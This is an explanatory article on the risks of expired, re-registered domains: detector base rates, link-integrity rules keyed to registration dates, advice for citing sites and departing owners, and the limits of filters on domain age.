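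### Why most alarms can be wrong

EchoLoc's flags are usually right partly because malicious sites are common among the domain names it examines. Malicious sites are much rarer among ordinary search results, so the detector would perform differently there.

Suppose that 36 of 6,500 sites in search results are bad, and that a detector finds 95% of the bad sites but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It would flag about 34 bad sites (0.95 × 36) and about 129 good ones (0.02 × 6,464), so only about one flag in five would be right. The 36 and 6,500 come from AIR's survey, although its 36 were unregistered domains, not bad sites.

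In general, if p is the share of sites that are bad, r the share of bad sites that the detector finds, and f the share of good sites that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

When p is this small, improving r helps little. A detector that found all 36 bad sites would add only two correct flags. Halving f to 1%, roughly EchoLoc's rate on its test data, would remove about 65 false alarms and make about one flag in three correct.

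Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector in the example classifies about 98% of sites correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 99.4%.

A better approach is to check ownership first. Suppose that 650 of the 6,500 sites, including all 36 bad ones, are on re-registered domains, and the engine runs the detector only on those. The detector still finds about 34 bad sites but wrongly flags only about 12 good ones, so nearly three flags in four are right. The 650 is an invented figure, and the example favours this approach because some bad sites would be on hacked domains that never lapsed, and half-built sites on new registrations might be wrongly flagged more often than established ones.

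### What citing sites can do

A clinic can look up Larkmoor's registration as easily as a search engine can. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that names in the two check-once systems mostly lapsed around the anniversaries of their registration, so they suggest rechecking once a year. Larkmoor's registration expired on 1 March. A check on 1 June would show the new creation date, but by then the company would have been receiving the clinic's visitors for about two weeks. A check in late April would show the name in redemption, in time for the editor to remove the link. If she had also saved a copy of the page, she could link to that instead, as Wikipedia's editors do when they mark a source as usurped.

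The link integrity management system (LiMS) that So and colleagues published in 2025 can automate the check. Its ready-made "domain lifecycle" rule blocks requests to any domain registered more recently than a set threshold, unless the administrator has exempted it. The system takes the registration date from WHOIS or estimates it from records of past DNS queries. Unlike a hash check, the rule doesn't depend on the page's content, so a legitimate correction doesn't trigger it.

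So and colleagues justify the rule with the case of an analytics service that closed in 2014. Somebody re-registered its expired domain and used it to serve code that stole credit card numbers. According to a 2022 report, this affected more than 40 online shops. If the new registration was more recent than the threshold, the rule would have blocked the domain even for shops that had it on their lists of approved sources. The rule's exemptions need the same scrutiny, because a domain that an administrator exempts could later lapse and keep its exemption.

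So and colleagues tested whether the rule would interfere with ordinary websites. From ten Common Crawl snapshots covering about a year, they took the homepages of 85 sites and found the most recently registered domain that each one linked to. Over that period, 45 of the sites never linked to a newer domain. Most of the other sites they plotted added a new domain only occasionally, for instance when an organisation launched a service, but one long-running blog constantly linked to new places. An administrator could therefore raise the threshold over time and lower it briefly when adding a new link.

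Suppose a clinic blocks domains with registrations less than two years old. LiMS would stop its visitors from reaching the remedy company until May 2028. The rule wouldn't catch a domain sold at an expiry auction.

The test covered only homepages, and the clinic's link to Larkmoor is probably on a page about asthma. It also didn't measure how many attacks the rule catches. In general, LiMS's server may receive a harmless page while visitors receive a bad one. This shouldn't defeat the domain-lifecycle rule, which relies on the registration rather than the page. But LiMS's rule blocking domains below a chosen place in a popularity ranking would be weaker against lapsed names, because former visitors may keep a name's ranking up.

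### What a departing owner can do

The surest protection is for the owner to keep the domain. A charity that is closing can pay in advance for ten years of registration, the maximum. Researchers paid about $7 each for expired domains in 2019. At that price, ten years would cost about $70, although renewals often cost more.

Larkmoor would still need somebody to renew the name in 2036, so it might do better to transfer the name to another asthma charity before closing. The creation date would stay the same, and most ownership checks would show nothing unusual. That is the right result here, because the clinics' links would lead to an organisation they would probably accept.

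Owners are more likely to need this advice if other people depend on their domain. Muzammil and colleagues cite a study of American banks that closed or merged, which found that malicious buyers had re-registered 33% of the banks' expired domains. They also describe a domain that delivered files for other websites and expired in July 2025. Its subdomains were still receiving requests from thousands of addresses built into those sites. The new holder redirected the domain to a service for unauthorised downloads from social media.

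An owner who can't keep the name can still reduce the damage, but only while it has someone to do the work. Larkmoor could move every account that uses its email domain to another address and ask the clinics to remove their links. It could also take its pages down some months before the name expires, so that crawlers find errors and search engines have time to drop the pages.

### Honest new owners

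Most of the re-registered names that Muzammil and colleagues examined were not malicious, as far as EchoLoc could detect. An engine that excluded every re-registered domain would therefore exclude the Larkmoor walking club along with the remedy company.

Discounting old links is fairer than excluding the site. The club would start with the same standing as any other new site and would lose only the benefit of links people had made to the charity. Buyers of a working business have a better claim to keep its reputation, but they usually acquire the domain without letting it lapse. The rule based on creation dates doesn't affect them, because such a sale leaves the creation date unchanged.

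The rule is harsh on an owner who accidentally lets a name lapse and buys it back after its release. Muzammil and colleagues consider this uncommon because owners have several chances to recover a name before then. An engine could restore the old links if the same pages came back on the same server, or if the owner could show that he had held the name before. Matching pages alone wouldn't be enough, because a stranger can copy them from an archive.

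An answer engine could also leave the page in the results and warn readers, next to the citation, that the domain was registered again in May 2026 and that the links recommending it are older. This would be true of both the walking club and the company, so the warning wouldn't accuse anybody, and the engine wouldn't need to decide which new holders are honest. A parent who read it would know that the charity might no longer run the site.

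If warnings appeared beside many harmless sources, people would probably stop reading them, so it may be better to show them only when the answer depends on a re-registered domain. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to read a warning, so the engine could give the agent the registration date and require a second source, or a person's approval, before the agent runs a command or makes a payment based on the page. None of the studies described here tested how readers or agents respond to such warnings.

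### Buyers who wait

Many filters treat newly registered domains as suspicious. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) shows why this works against ordinary attackers. Among about 1.16 million attack domains, the median time between registration and first appearance in a database of suspicious sites was 60 days, and about 30% appeared within a week. For 90%, the gap was at most 403 days, so a filter that rejected domains for their first 403 days would have covered that 90% when they were first seen.

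It would also have rejected every honest site in its first 13 months. In the LiMS test, one organisation linked to a new site only 14 days after its domain was registered.

The figures are also less reliable for lapsed domains. The researchers left out any domain that the database had seen before its current creation date. That excludes re-registered domains recorded under an earlier holder, so the study probably omits many of the cases that matter most here. The lapsed domains that Lever and colleagues studied reached blacklists an average of 692 days after they expired, which suggests that an age limit of 403 days would miss many of them.

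A buyer can get around any age limit by registering the name, renewing it once or twice and publishing later. Waiting is risky if the buyer wants search traffic, because a search engine may drop a site that stays blank for a year.

The rule that discounts old links has no such time limit. If the remedy company waits until 2029, the clinics' links from 2014 will still be older than its registration, so it would have to attract new links, as any new site does. The rule works only if the engine has the date the current epoch began, which the registration record doesn't show after an expiry auction.
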